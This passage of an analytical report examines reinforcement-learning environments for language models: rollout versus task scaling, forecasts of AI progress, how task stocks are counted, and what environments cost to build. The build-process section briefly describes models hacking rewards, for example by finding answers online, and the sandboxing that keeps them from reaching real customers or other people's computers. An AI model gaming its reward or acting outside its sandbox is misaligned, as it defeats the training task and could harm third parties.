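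where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a step, $n$ the group size and $M$ the number of steps.

The best group size (the number of rollouts per problem) grew with the compute budget, then levelled off at 512 on a set of 6,000 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Groups of 2,048 did no better. Varying the number of problems per step changed the validation score by 1.9%, while varying group size changed it by 9.2%. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size hardly mattered when they held the total batch size fixed, but they only tried groups of 8 to 32.

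$B_p$ is the number of problems in one step, not the total stock, so this is not evidence that tasks matter less than rollouts. When Cheng and colleagues cut the stock from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size fell to 256, and groups of 512 made the model overfit and do worse on new problems. A small stock thus limits how much compute a laboratory can use well.

Adding rollouts also worked poorly on tasks that were too hard. On problems the untrained model solved at most once in 16 attempts, very large groups of rollouts gave worse final results than moderate ones. Cheng and colleagues think this is because so many of the extra rollouts go to problems the model never solves.

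A theoretical paper on learning from human preferences, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt. But it counts only compute, and a new prompt adds almost none. The paper also considers the case where each prompt takes a fixed amount of compute to process. The best number of rollouts per prompt then rises with the two-thirds power of that amount, measured relative to the compute for one rollout. If the same rule held for the price of buying a task, tasks that cost eight times as much would justify four times as many rollouts on each.

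Other researchers, like Xiong and colleagues, give some tasks more rollouts than others. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how to set the number of rollouts from estimated pass rates, and *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) extends the idea to a single budget for the whole run. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) covers another variant that also divides the budget among partly finished attempts. These methods both save compute and make a stock of tasks last longer, so their success wouldn't support one diagnosis over the other.

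### Telling a compute limit from a task limit

When a model stops improving, researchers can test whether the limit is tasks or compute by trying new tasks and, separately, more rollouts on the old ones. The limit is tasks if only the new tasks restart progress, and compute if only the extra rollouts do.

Two overlapping teams led from Nvidia each tried one of these remedies on the same small model, which had 1.5 billion weights and had levelled off after 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 512. The model's mathematics scores began to rise again, whereas with 16 rollouts they stayed flat and then fell. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) added about 700,000 new multiple-choice questions. Over 1,100 GPU-hours, the model gained 2.71 percentage points in mathematics and 3.48 in science, compared with 0.63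 and 0.13 when it continued training on the old tasks alone.

Both remedies worked, probably because they increased the supply of tasks that produce a mixture of successes and failures. Lu and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the model's 136,000 old tasks still did. A task with a 0.5% pass rate has about an 8% chance of producing a mixture in 16 rollouts, but a 92% chance in 512. Larger groups of rollouts therefore make some exhausted tasks useful again, and new tasks replace exhausted ones.

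When more rollouts and new tasks would both work, the choice depends on price. Going from 16 to 512 rollouts adds about $50 per task at $0.10 a rollout, the bottom of Greenblatt's range. At the $7.50 a rollout that Mechanize assumed, it adds about $3,700, more than most tasks cost in early 2026. A developer of small mathematics models might therefore be right to buy compute, while a laboratory training agents on long software tasks might be right to buy tasks. Stronger models may also run out of useful tasks sooner. When Lu and colleagues applied the old recipe to a 4-billion-weight Alibaba Qwen model, it levelled off after only about 300 steps, then improved again with new tasks.

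A more decisive experiment would start from one stalled model and spend the same amount of money on each of four options: more steps with the old setup, larger groups, new tasks, and a mixture of these. The new tasks would need to match the old ones in difficulty and subject. In *Golden Goose*, the largest gain came in science, where the old tasks were scarcest, so the new questions may have helped by covering missing subjects. If none of the options led to further improvement, the training recipe or the model itself would be the more likely cause of the stall. Changing the method can also help a stalled model improve, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) report for techniques that draw new signal from solved problems.

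Without training anything, a laboratory can get an early indication of whether more rollouts would help by sampling more and more attempts at each of its existing tasks. If the share of tasks with both successes and failures keeps rising, more rollouts can still add training signal. If the share levels off well below 100%, the model has either mastered the remaining tasks or cannot do them at all, and more rollouts on those tasks would be wasted.

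## Two arguments that more environments will not speed up progress

A laboratory that had enough good environments might still not progress faster. Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that better environments would keep AI progress on its current trend but not speed it up. In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) argued that models that need special training for each skill are still far from general intelligence, however many environments laboratories buy.

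### Already in the trend

Greenblatt was answering people who believed that laboratories had scaled up the compute for reinforcement learning but spent it on poor environments, so capabilities would leap once good ones arrived. He replied that laboratories had been acquiring better environments all along, and that this probably produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He therefore considers continued improvement "already priced into the existing trend". He expects better environments to matter a great deal over the following year or two, but mainly by keeping progress from slowing.

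He thinks most long-running trends work this way. Each advance looks like a breakthrough to the people making it, but the trend is the sum of many such advances and would flatten without them. He counts perhaps two large breaks from trend in the last 20 years, or about one per decade: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, large-scale generative pretraining.

One objection is that laboratories only recently began to care about the quality of environments, so the trend can't yet include the benefit. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort has to come from other work that was probably almost as useful. Companies shift their priorities all the time, and the trend already includes the effect of those shifts. He concedes that progress would exceed the trend if good environments were a much better use of resources than everything else, but he saw little public evidence for this.

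Another objection is that laboratories have botched their training runs and will make faster progress once they run them properly. Greenblatt agrees that they often botch the largest runs, since they get only one or a few attempts at each new scale. But by the time they master one scale they are already attempting the next, so some waste is normal. He argues that a laboratory that kept failing at full size could train at a quarter of that size until it had fixed the problems, so mistakes should rarely reduce effective compute by more than a factor of four, which he equates with about half a year of progress. He also sees no reason to expect a sudden threshold at which AI begins building good environments for itself.

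None of this depends on environments being too expensive for laboratories to buy. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. Five percent of those budgets is $1.5 billion and $300 million, so he took $1 billion as a plausible amount for a large laboratory to spend on environments. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000.

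He equates $100 with an hour of a decent software engineer's time, so the budget pays for 10 million hours of work. Barnett and colleagues calculated 6,000 years of task-time, or about 53 million hours. To supply that much practice, each hour of building would have to yield more than five hours of task-time. This may be feasible, because builders can often produce many similar environments in one batch.

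### The forecast and the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides a fairly clean test. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, six reasoning models set records between September 2024 and August 2025, before Greenblatt wrote. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14 points a year. The table extends that line to the later record models.

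| Record model | Release | Score on the earlier line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

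The scores start about two points below the line and end slightly above it. Epoch's uncertainty on a single score is roughly three points either way, so this is not evidence of a bend.

The index did start rising faster at an earlier point. Models without reasoning training had gained only 6 points a year, and in April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently driven by reasoning models. Training on checkable tasks therefore probably sped up progress when it was new. Greenblatt's claim is about the effect of improving the tasks for a method that laboratories already use.

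His forecast looks worse on a different measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. Greenblatt extrapolated that models would manage half of all month-long, easily checked tasks within three years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching a working month in three years would require a doubling roughly every six months. Greenblatt later estimated that the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025, faster than his forecast implied.

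Time horizons are hard to compare across years. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also warned that its 2026 set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counts against the scenario in the post *METR Time Horizons*, which suggested that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from a scale-up of reinforcement learning that would soon run out, slowing growth from 2026.

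Greenblatt revised his view in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Several models had beaten his expectations, and he now expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. He thought public models already had a horizon between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about two and a half years ahead of his extrapolation, though for a narrower class of tasks. He had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times the one on METR's tasks, but it looked more like 20 times. He explained that easy checking helps in two ways: companies can train on these tasks directly, and a trained model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work. This makes checkers look more important than his 2025 post suggested, but it does not isolate the effect of better environments.

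More evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise little change in pace, but unreleased models rule this out. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

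Part of Anthropic's gain may have been catching up. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026. That is a rate of 22 points a year, while the overall record rose at about 15. Even if the rest of the gain is a real break in the trend, METR attributes it to AI help with research, which may include building environments. Greenblatt argued against a different claim, that buying better environments would cause a jump.

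So the public index supports Greenblatt on the narrow question. It doesn't show that environments are unimportant, as a simple formula makes clear. Suppose the supply of good environments doubles $n$ times a year, each doubling adds $a$ points to the index, and everything else adds $r$ points a year. The index then rises each year by

$$g = a\,n + r.$$

With two doublings a year, a rise of 14 points could come from $a = 5$ and $r = 4$, or from $a = 1$ and $r = 12$. Environments contribute 10 of the 14 points in the first case and 2 in the second, but both cases produce the same straight line. A laboratory limited by environments, as in the first case, would stay on the line only if it kept doubling its supply, and would fall to 4 points a year if it stopped. To exceed the trend, it would have to double its supply more often without diverting so much effort from other work that the fall in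 $r$ cancelled the gain. We can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how fast the supply of good environments grew, which can't be inferred from the index.

### Learning in advance and learning on the job

Companies are building environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that training these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent. By AGI he means something like AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He is therefore puzzled by people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about scaling up reinforcement learning.

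Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that laboratories prepare their slides differently, so each lab might need its own training pipeline, and then another for its next small task. A human assistant learns from a few corrections and applies the lesson to new cases.

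Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company and its circumstances. Another reply is that laboratories only need to train a model to do AI research, and it will then work out how to make models learn as people do. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He also notes that laboratories buy training for skills such as using PowerPoint, which automating AI research does not require, and infers that they expect their models to go on generalising poorly.

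That inference is weak because a lab unsure when on-the-job learning will arrive has good reason to buy office environments, which can earn revenue within a year or two. Patel himself thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

The dilemma also assumes that training in advance and learning on the job are alternatives. In a reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, one reader suggested that enough varied environments might produce agents that can enter an unfamiliar situation, take notes and work things out, much as varied text gave models a general understanding of the world. If training transfers this broadly, environments would be the way to get on-the-job learning.

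The same reader questioned Patel's scepticism about automated research. AI could speed up the people looking for a new learning method, even if it does not discover one alone. METR's findings at Anthropic lend this some support, since models without human-like learning appear to have roughly doubled the company's pace while human researchers remained in charge. If the search for on-the-job learning sped up as much, Patel's estimate of five to ten years would fall to between two and a half and five. But the company's pace was measured by benchmark scores, and the work that raises them may not produce a new way of learning.

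### One skill at a time

Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares hiring experts to write questions and examples of reasoning to the "expert systems era", when programmers tried to turn specialists' knowledge into explicit rules. Millidge sees the need for so much expert effort as a sign that models lack the core ability to learn. He also thinks covering all human skills this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

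Under the opposing hypothesis, the learner is the whole company. The company finds a valuable skill that its models lack, builds environments for it, includes them in the next training run, then moves on to another skill. This process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if each model learned far less efficiently than a person. The reader who replied to Patel supposed that a model would need a thousand times as much data as a human, but that tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it, so the company could acquire a skill faster than a person. The method fails for skills that copies can't practise in parallel. The reader's example is winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

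Total cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. If each of a thousand occupations required the whole $1 billion in Greenblatt's illustration, the bill would be $1 trillion, while Patel says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. What matters more is how many workplaces share a skill. If building the training for a task costs $K$, and $N$ workplaces each spend $h$ hours a year on the task at an hourly wage $w$, the training pays for itself within a year, ignoring the cost of running the model, when

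$$N\,h\,w > K.$$

Suppose training a model to recognise macrophages costs $50,000 and saves a laboratory 100 hours a year at $50 an hour. One laboratory would save $5,000 a year and take ten years to recover the cost. If the same training works in a thousand laboratories, it saves $5 million a year. Patel's example assumes that for much of what people do at work, the number of workplaces that can use the same training ($N$) is close to one. The pipeline hypothesis requires $N$ to be large, or AI to make the cost of training ($K$) very small. Neither side offers a measurement of how work divides between shared and local skills.

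Evidence from late 2026 partly supports Patel on skills that have no convenient checker. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These results would also be expected if the pipeline had simply reached mathematics and programming first. They are stronger evidence against the hope that training in those fields will by itself improve skills in the others.

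### Rate and destination

Greenblatt's argument is about the rate of progress. It leaves open how far training on environments can eventually go, and even his slower extrapolation had models completing month-long tasks by 2028. Patel's argument is mainly about how far this training can go. He grants that models keep getting more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, but denies that adding one trained skill after another will produce a worker who can learn an unfamiliar job. He also cites Ord's pessimistic estimate of how reinforcement learning scales, which bears on the rate, but his dilemma doesn't depend on it.

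Someone can therefore accept either argument and reject the other. If a sudden improvement in environments made benchmark scores rise twice as fast, Greenblatt would be wrong, but Patel could still reply that the models had only learned more skills in advance. If a model learned to read a new laboratory's slides from a few spoken corrections, Patel's objection would be much weaker, even if the Epoch index kept rising by 14 points a year.

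## How many tasks and environments exist

Greenblatt's claim that better environments are already part of the trend would be easier to judge if we knew how fast the supply of good environments has grown. This is hard to measure because some developers report tasks and others report environments, and in published collections one environment can hold anywhere from a single task to about 15,000. In addition, many tasks are near-copies of each other, some collections are private, and a task that greatly improved last year's model may not improve this year's at all.

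### One stock, several sizes

A hypothetical company has built working copies of 20 office applications and written 400 task templates for them. In one template, the model must find the customer with the largest unpaid invoice and draft a reminder. A program fills in new names, dates and sums to turn each template into 1,000 instances, each of which would take a person 15 minutes. The company's current model has a pass rate between 2% and 90% on 140 of the templates, almost always solves another 60, and almost never solves the other 200. Its next model almost always solves 280, almost never solves 70, and has a pass rate in between on only 50.

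| Unit | Size of the stock |
|---|---|
| Environments | 20 |
| Distinct tasks (templates) | 400 |
| Generated instances | 400,000 |
| Task-time, counting every instance | 11.4 years |
| Task-time, counting each template once | 100 hours |
| Templates at a useful pass rate, current model | 140 |
| Templates at a useful pass rate, next model | 50 |

All of these figures are correct. The company's sales staff would probably quote the 400,000, but a laboratory about to train its next model should ask about the 50. Measuring task-time allows a five-minute puzzle and a week-long project to be added together, but it doesn't settle how to count copies. The same stock holds either 11 years of practice or two and a half working weeks, depending on how copies are counted.

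The true value of 1,000 instances lies somewhere between one task and 1,000. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household tend to give similar answers. Let $k$ be the number of templates, $m$ the number of instances of each, and $\rho$ the overlap between what two instances of one template teach, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The stock is then worth about

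$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With an overlap of 0.01, the 400,000 instances are worth about 36,000 tasks. With 0.1 they are worth 4,000, and with 0.5 only 800. Even a small overlap removes most of the apparent stock, so a count of instances means little unless the developer also gives the number of templates.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for counting tasks and environments. Two tasks are distinct if the numerical representations of their descriptions lie more than a set distance apart. Two environments differ in structure if they differ in their tools, the form of their stored data, the effects of actions or the way the verifier connects to them. New content alone isn't enough. The paper also counts "worlds", meaning separate repositories, apps, websites or bodies of text.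 Its 128 software-engineering environments contain only 11 worlds because many are variants built on the same repository.

The size of their mathematics and coding experiments depends even more on the unit counted. The experiments all use one world, a server that runs Python. The standard settings were 256 environment structures and 10,240 tasks, which the researchers combined into 256,000 pairs, with eight attempts at each, or about two million attempts in total.

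He et al. call the supply of data for training agents "effectively unbounded" because programs can now generate it. This is reasonable for instances but less so for worlds. In their experiments, changing only an environment's random seed or starting state barely helped, while adding new repositories or apps helped a good deal. If this holds generally, $\rho$ is well above zero for instances of the same template.

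### Tasks that expire

The imaginary company lost 90 useful templates between one model and the next without deleting anything. Real developers also select tasks by difficulty when they prepare a training run. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5, kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models from other companies could solve. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai also removed any search question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. A published count therefore often includes only the tasks that were hard enough for one particular model.

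The number of usable tasks also depends on how many attempts the developer made at each one. For one set of synthetic tasks, DeepSeek kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Endless Terminals, a system described in the blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, used 16 attempts by a frontier model instead, and lost roughly half of the tasks that had passed earlier checks. A task that a model solves 2% of the time has an 87% chance of being kept after 100 attempts but only a 28% chance after 16, so two developers could start with the same tasks and model and report very different numbers of tasks.

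Running totals are also misleading because tasks expire. Suppose a company builds 100,000 useful tasks every year, and each year half of its existing useful tasks expire. After five years it has built 500,000 tasks, but only about 194,000 are still useful. The total built would keep growing by 100,000 a year, while the number of useful tasks would level off at 200,000.

Rewording an expired task doesn't help much. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a paper on generating environments, gives the example of a file-merging task with an estimated pass rate of 100%, for which another close paraphrase would provide little learning signal. A harder version may still work. For a command-line task with an estimated pass rate of 75%, the researchers projected that added complexity would lower the rate to 50%. Whether the harder version counts as a new task or a revision of the old one is again a matter of convention.

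### Published counts

The number of tasks per environment varies widely across published reports. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 120,000 code tasks and describes training on them as using about 120,000 environments, or roughly one task each. DeepSeek's general-purpose agent tasks average 2.4 per environment. SWE-smith, the largest of the open software-engineering sets whose sizes are given in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), has 50,000 tasks in just over 250 environments, or about 200 each. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments from OpenReward, an online hub, with a total of 2,201,439 tasks, or about 15,000 per environment.

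The last column of the table converts the counts to task-time, at five minutes for each of DeepSeek-R1's questions other than bug fixes, an hour for each software task, and half an hour for everything else. The five-minute figure comes from Barnett and colleagues, and the other two are round guesses. Years are counted at 24 hours a day to match their 10,000-year figure.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number | Task-time |
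|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Reasoning questions, including 8,000 bug fixes | 88,000 | 1.7 years |
| *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* | October 2025 | SWE-smith: software tasks in over 250 environments | 50,000 | 5.7 years |
| Same | October 2025 | R2E-Gym: software tasks from 13 repositories | 8,100 | 0.9 years |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Software tasks | 24,667 | 2.8 years |
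| Same | December 2025 | Search tasks | 50,275 | 2.9 years |
| Same | December 2025 | Tasks solved by running code in a notebook | 5,908 | 0.3 years |
| Same | December 2025 | General tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments | 4,417 | 0.3 years |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | January 2026 | Code tasks | 120,000 | 13.7 years |
| Same | January 2026 | Search tasks | 150,000 | 8.6 years |
| Same | January 2026 | General tasks in synthetic environments | 50,000 | 2.9 years |
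| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Software environments, from thousands of repositories | over 10,000 | over 1.1 years |
| Same | February 2026 | Command-line environments | "thousands" | unknown |
| Zarov and colleagues | November 2026 | Tasks in 147 environments | 2,201,439 | 126 years |
| Same | November 2026 | Distinct tasks used in training | 30,509 | 1.7 years |

The number of tasks in DeepSeek's two reports fell slightly over a year, from 88,000 to 85,267, but total task-time grew almost fourfold as the company moved from exam-style questions to work with tools. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because the later one covers only tasks for agents and leaves out mathematics and other plain reasoning questions.

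A mix-up of units may also explain the 600,000 mathematics problems that Barnett and colleagues attributed to DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek collected roughly that many reasoning samples for supervised fine-tuning. Each sample is a worked answer for the model to imitate, and one problem can have several.

The table's rows can't simply be added up, because the stocks may overlap. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all turned public bug reports on GitHub into tasks, so the same bug may appear in all three of their stocks. Among the open sets, DeepSWE's 4,500 or so problems are a subset of R2E-Gym, and another set of 7,249 is a subset of SWE-rebench.

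The supply of raw material is much larger than any of these collections of tasks. DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of bug reports and repairs and got 24,667 software tasks, at most about one for every 80 pairs. It filtered the pairs for quality, then had an AI agent install each program and its dependencies. It kept a pair only if the known repair made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. Xiaomi's automated installation succeeded 70% of the time. Pairs that can't be made into tasks may still be useful as text. Z.ai used about 10 million bug-and-repair pairs as ordinary text in mid-training, roughly a thousand times the number of software environments it reports.

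### The distance to 10,000 years

The stocks in the table total about 166 years of task-time, even with every overlap left in. That is less than 2% of the 10,000 years that Barnett and colleagues think a very large reinforcement learning run would need. The OpenReward tasks make up three-quarters of the 166 years, and their length is a guess. If they average five minutes instead of thirty, the total drops to about 62 years.

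Under different assumptions, the need can fall from 10,000 years of task-time to about 570, but that is still more than three times the total in the table and more than 20 times Xiaomi's stock. Longer tasks could close the gap. Xiaomi's 320,000 tasks would supply 10,000 years if each took a person about 274 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The 2.2 million OpenReward tasks would each have to take 40 hours. Barnett and colleagues propose longer tasks of this kind, in which models rebuild whole programs that would each take a person about a month. A future stock could therefore hold far more task-time than today's while containing fewer tasks.

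The 10,000-year figure is for a training run far larger than DeepSeek-R1's, so it doesn't mean that developers are short of tasks now. Zarov and colleagues used only 1.4% of the tasks available to them. But their training program selected which environments and tasks to draw, so the unused tasks may include many that were less useful for training. Without pass rates for those tasks, it's unclear whether there was a large surplus of good tasks or a shortage.

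### Private stocks

The data company Scale sells environments for office work, coding and other uses through its catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*. The catalogue describes one set as tasks that each need 50 to 100 calls to software tools, and another as real problems in real repositories, but doesn't give the number of tasks in either. Scale calls the list a preview and says more is in production.

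Catalogue sizes alone are not enough to calculate the total number of environments in the industry. Scale licenses ready-made sets, so several laboratories could hold the same one, and adding up their holdings would count it several times. Laboratories also build their own environments. A laboratory's budget gives only a rough idea of how many environments it has, because prices vary so much.

The most useful disclosure from a closed laboratory would describe the tasks and environments used in a particular training run. It would include the number of distinct tasks, the rule for deciding which tasks count as distinct, and the number of separate environments. Outsiders would also need the distribution of human completion times, and of the model's pass rates before and after the run, to know how many of the tasks were no longer useful for training it.

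### A number that could be tracked

Pretraining data has a common unit, the token. Token counts don't measure quality, but a developer can remove duplicates from any text, count the tokens and compare the total with last year's. Barnett and colleagues expressed GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens as tens of thousands of years of human writing. Z.ai still counts text much more precisely than tasks. It puts the text from its bug reports and repairs at about 160 billion unique tokens, but says only that it has "thousands" of command-line environments.

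The nearest equivalent for reinforcement learning would be useful task-time. For a model $M$ and a stock of $n$ distinct tasks, let $t_i$ be the time a skilled person needs for task $i$ and $p_i(M)$ the model's pass rate on it. Then

$$U(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,0.02 \le p_i(M) \le 0.9\,\right],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the pass rate is in the range and 0 if it isn't. The limits are a choice, but every developer would have to use the same ones. The imaginary company's 400 templates, each counted once, have a useful task-time of 35 hours for its current model and 12.5 hours for the next. A broken verifier can still produce a pass rate in the right range, so developers would have to remove faulty tasks first.

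The count of useful tasks also depends on which model is used to measure it. If developers kept using an old model, every new task too hard for it would count as useless, and the stock would seem to stagnate as builders moved on to harder tasks. Each new model would therefore need its own measurement at the start of its reinforcement learning. Laboratories already produce much of the data, because they score many rollouts on each task during training, and they could publish the total without revealing the tasks.

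Tracking these totals over time would show whether the supply of tasks was keeping up with computing power. If a laboratory used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on each new model as on the last, while useful task-time only doubled, it would have to run more rollouts on each task, run longer ones or repeat its tasks more often. If useful task-time also rose tenfold, it would not need to make any of these changes.

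## What laboratories pay for environments and who builds them

Outsiders know more about what environments cost than about how many a laboratory has. Prices and vendors' revenues are therefore another way to judge whether good tasks are scarce, provided it's clear what work the money pays for.

### How a builder makes an environment

To build an environment that trains a model to manage customer accounts in a sales program such as Salesforce, a builder needs people who do that work for a living, and usually finds them through a firm such as Mercor, Handshake or Surge. Kourabi and Patel report that these experts work part time or full time, typically on contracts of at least a quarter. AfterQuery, a San Francisco vendor founded in February 2025, claims a network of nearly 100,000 professionals but has a staff of about 30, according to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026). Few of these experts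 need to know machine learning. Barber and Denain's interviewees put more weight on knowledge of the field, skill at prompting and a sense of how people use the software.

Software engineers build the application. For a simple website, environment companies often hire developers overseas to copy the interface. More ambitious builders connect several copied applications, so that a model writing code can get a Slack message partway through that asks for a different feature. Bespoke Labs, which had raised $40 million by July 2026, builds simulated firms with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The model also needs a way to operate the software. One start-up, HUD, sells tools that put a program in a container and add a layer that turns commands such as "click here" into actions, returns the result and records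 everything for later training.

Coding environments are built from real code, and much of the work is getting old programs to run again. The SWE-rebench project began with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5%, even with an AI model writing the installation instructions. Private code is in high demand, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their repositories. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes vendors spending heavily on companies' code and its history of bugs and repairs.

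An expert then writes the tasks. Each needs a prompt, a starting state (say, an account with three overdue invoices), a worked solution, and either an exact check or a scoring rubric. A second person attempts the task without seeing the solution. This blind solve shows that the task is possible, and it should also reveal instructions that made sense only to their author.

Next, a tester looks for ways to hack the reward, such as finding the answer online, and the builder closes each gap before the tester tries again. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". The builder also runs current models on the task and adjusts its difficulty until they succeed at a useful rate. At Greenblatt's guess of $0.10 to $1 per rollout, 64 attempts cost about $6 to $64, which is cheap compared with paying an expert to rewrite the task.

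The builder also has to isolate the environment from real systems. Otherwise, a practice email could reach a real customer, and a model with open internet access could look up solutions or interfere with other people's computers. Kourabi and Patel believe that in most domains Anthropic makes its vendors use specific sandbox frameworks, which are standard ways of isolating software. They attribute this to the overhead of managing many vendors, but shared frameworks should also make isolation easier to check.

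The interviews don't give hours for each step, but managing the task writers and checking their work remain the hardest parts to scale. The vendors also seem to be short of experienced staff. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) describes Mercor sending employees of a rival, micro1, unsolicited messages offering cash signing bonuses.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain collected most of the public prices in early 2026. Kourabi and Patel are the source for the simple website copy.

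| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| One vendor's contract | $300,000 to over $1 million, often per quarter |

The figure for Slack comes from one interviewee, and the exclusivity premium from two founders who gave it independently. The price range for tasks has broader support and also fits the contract sizes. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) mentions a Mercor project in which specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training an open Alibaba model. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million.

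Prices at the low end of the range cover very little labour. If two-thirds of the price goes to contractors, as it does at Mercor, and an expert costs $100 an hour, a $200 task pays for about 80 minutes of work and a $2,000 task for about 13 hours. Eighty minutes seems too short for writing a new task, a blind solve and several rounds of attacks on the verifier. A $200 task is more likely to be a variant of an existing one, one the vendor will sell to several customers, or one that was not fully checked.

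Each task's cost also includes a share of the application's price. The next table shows this calculation for tasks bought at $1,000 each.

| Tasks per application | Total per task, $20,000 copy | Total per task, $300,000 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,400 | $7,000 |
| 200 | $1,100 | $2,500 |
| 500 | $1,040 | $1,600 |

For 200 tasks on a simple website, the experts' work on the tasks costs about ten times as much as the site. For the same number of tasks on a rich copy of a website, the software costs more than the tasks. A buyer can reduce the software's share of the cost by reusing the copy. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT Agent at about $20,000 each, and that laboratories keep such copies for later models.

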